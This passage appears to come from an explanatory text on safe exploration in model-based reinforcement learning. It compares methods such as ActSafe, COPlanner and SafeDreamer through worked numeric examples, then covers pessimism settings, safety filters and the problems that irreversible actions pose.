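An agent that extends its safe set in small steps can't cross a dangerous gap. Suppose a slot in the table separates the block from a wide, safe area. Gentle pushes leave the block short of the slot, medium pushes drop it in, and strong pushes carry it across. The strong pushes are safe, but the agent can't build up to them from the gentle ones without trying the unsafe medium pushes in between. The theorem compares ActSafe only with policies that the agent can reach through certified steps, so it doesn't guarantee that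 the agent will get across.

Too much pessimism can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would reduce its uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 25, and a policy has a predicted cost of 5 and a total uncertainty of 4. With $\lambda=3$, the pessimistic cost is $5+3\times4=17$, so the agent can run the policy. If the data reduces the uncertainty to 1, the pessimistic cost falls to 8. With $\lambda=6$, the pessimistic cost is 29, so the agent rejects the policy. It will keep rejecting it unless data from similar policies reduces the uncertainty enough.

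A low $\lambda$ avoids this problem but leaves less protection if the model is wrong. The right value depends on the ratio of the model's errors to its estimated uncertainty, and the agent can't measure that ratio in places it has never been. An engineer who sees the agent stuck this way could lower $\lambda$, but a supervised trial would be better because it provides evidence.

Another approach lets the agent plan freely and has a separate safety filter change any dangerous action just before the agent carries it out. As and colleagues note that a filter can work with almost any learning agent but can make exploration arbitrarily bad. Suppose a curious agent keeps planning to push the block over the edge, and the filter replaces each push with the same gentle nudge. The agent learns nothing new about the edge, so its planner keeps proposing the same push. ActSafe avoids this particular loop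 by planning within the limit from the start, so it looks for the most informative push among those allowed.

### Cautious in imagination, bold in reality

Some agents use pessimism for a different purpose, to protect their training from errors in the world model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, built an agent that avoids uncertainty in imagination and seeks it in the real environment. For each possible action, it imagines a few steps ahead and calculates

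$$\text{score} = \text{total predicted reward} + \alpha \times \text{total uncertainty}$$

In imagined rollouts, $\alpha$ is negative, so the policy trains mostly on predictions the models agree on. When the agent acts for real, $\alpha$ is positive, so it collects data where the models disagree.

In one set of experiments, $\alpha$ was −2 in imagination and 1 in the real environment. Suppose a push near the middle of the table has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, while a push near the edge has a predicted reward of 9 and an uncertainty of 4. In imagination, the middle push scores 8 and the edge push scores 1. In the real environment, the middle push scores 11 and the edge push scores 13. The agent therefore avoids the edge in imagination, where it can't break anything, but chooses it in the real environment, where it can.

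This suits the aim of learning quickly. Adding COPlanner to DreamerV3 more than doubled how efficiently it used real data on eight simulated control tasks, and raised its final performance by 9.6%. When Wang and colleagues tested the two parts separately, seeking uncertainty in the environment brought most of the benefit. Caution in imagination helped less, and in one task with rare rewards it caused a run to fail completely, probably because the policy avoided the uncertain states where the reward was.

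COPlanner has no safety limit, so its caution in imagined rollouts doesn't protect a real robot. It does use predicted reward to choose real actions, which may steer the robot away from some accidents, but only if the reward penalizes those accidents and the model predicts them.

In *Bounded Exploration with World Model Uncertainty in Soft Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Qiao, Williams and colleagues (2024) have an agent sample about 100 actions from its task policy and favour those its models disagree about most. They suggest this should be safer than adding uncertainty to the reward, because the agent considers only actions that might help with its task. They tested the method only in simulation and measured only reward, so the results don't show whether it is safer. Early in training, the task policy may also propose dangerous actions because it hasn't yet learned to avoid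 them.

### Choosing by predicted harm

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trains a world model to predict safety costs as well as rewards. In one version, the agent imagines many sequences of actions before each move and keeps those with a predicted cost below a set limit. If enough of them pass, it favours the ones with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise, it favours the ones with the lowest predicted cost, even if they are over the limit. This fallback is sensible for a system such as a moving car, which has to act even when every option looks bad.

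Unlike ActSafe, SafeDreamer adds nothing to the predicted cost to allow for its model's uncertainty, so a dangerous route passes the safety check if the model mistakenly predicts that it is harmless. SafeDreamer also doesn't need a safe policy to start from, because its first data comes from random actions.

In five simulated navigation tasks, one version of SafeDreamer finished with penalties for unsafe behavior 94.3% lower than earlier model-based agents that earned similar rewards. Huang and colleagues found that the reduction depended heavily on the quality of the world model, including how well it could reconstruct what the robot saw. They left tests on physical robots to future work.

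These results mainly describe the agent after training, when its model has already learned about the obstacles. An agent can be very safe by then and still have caused a lot of damage during training. When As and colleagues compared the two methods during training, the same version of SafeDreamer generally did worse than ActSafe on both safety and reward. The comparison isn't exact, because they ran ActSafe with an older type of world model and used a nonzero cost limit.

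*VLM-SAFE* (2025), a method for autonomous driving, avoids this damage by learning from recorded data. It trains a policy in imagined rollouts that include safety estimates. The car doesn't have to explore during this training, but the policy also can't learn about dangers missing from the recordings.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Every ActSafe episode begins from the same state, so what happens in one episode doesn't affect the next. But if a push breaks a physical arm, there may not be another episode. The cost function may not reflect this difference. If an engineer assigns a cost of 1 to every collision, one that breaks the arm counts the same as one that only bumps it.

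The starting state can also make screening look easier than it is. In Huang and colleagues' navigation tasks, the robot starts in a safe area and could avoid all safety penalties by standing still, so it has at least one safe policy from the beginning. A car already moving on a motorway can't rely on this, because stopping there is dangerous.

Some actions are harmless but irreversible. In the earlier example, the agent needed four pushes to find the lead weight. Sawing the block open would reveal the weight in one trial, so an agent that maximizes information per trial would use the saw. But then it could never learn how the intact block slides, tips or rolls. If it pushes the block first, it can still saw it open later.

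An irreversible action also can't be repeated under the same conditions. Suppose an agent has one glass and considers every probability from 0 to 100% that it will break when dropped equally plausible. If the agent drops the glass and it breaks, its estimate of that probability rises from 50% to only 67%, and it has no glass left to test. It also can't find out whether the same glass would have survived a drop from half the height. Other glasses can help answer these questions if they are similar enough, but some things, such as a particular person's trust, are unique.

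An agent could try to screen out irreversible actions by using its model to predict whether it could return to its starting state afterward. This check can miss irreversible actions because imagined rollouts can drift back toward familiar states, as Berger and colleagues found. A block that has fallen off the table may reappear on it in the rollout, making the fall look reversible.

Real trials provide better evidence. The agent can push the block 1 centimetre toward the edge and pull it back, then try 2 centimetres, and so on, trusting only the distances from which it has retrieved the block. This works well as long as retrieving the block becomes gradually harder, because the agent can notice the difficulty and stop. But on a table, the block is easy to retrieve until it falls off the edge, so the agent will have no warning unless it has some other way to know where the table ends.
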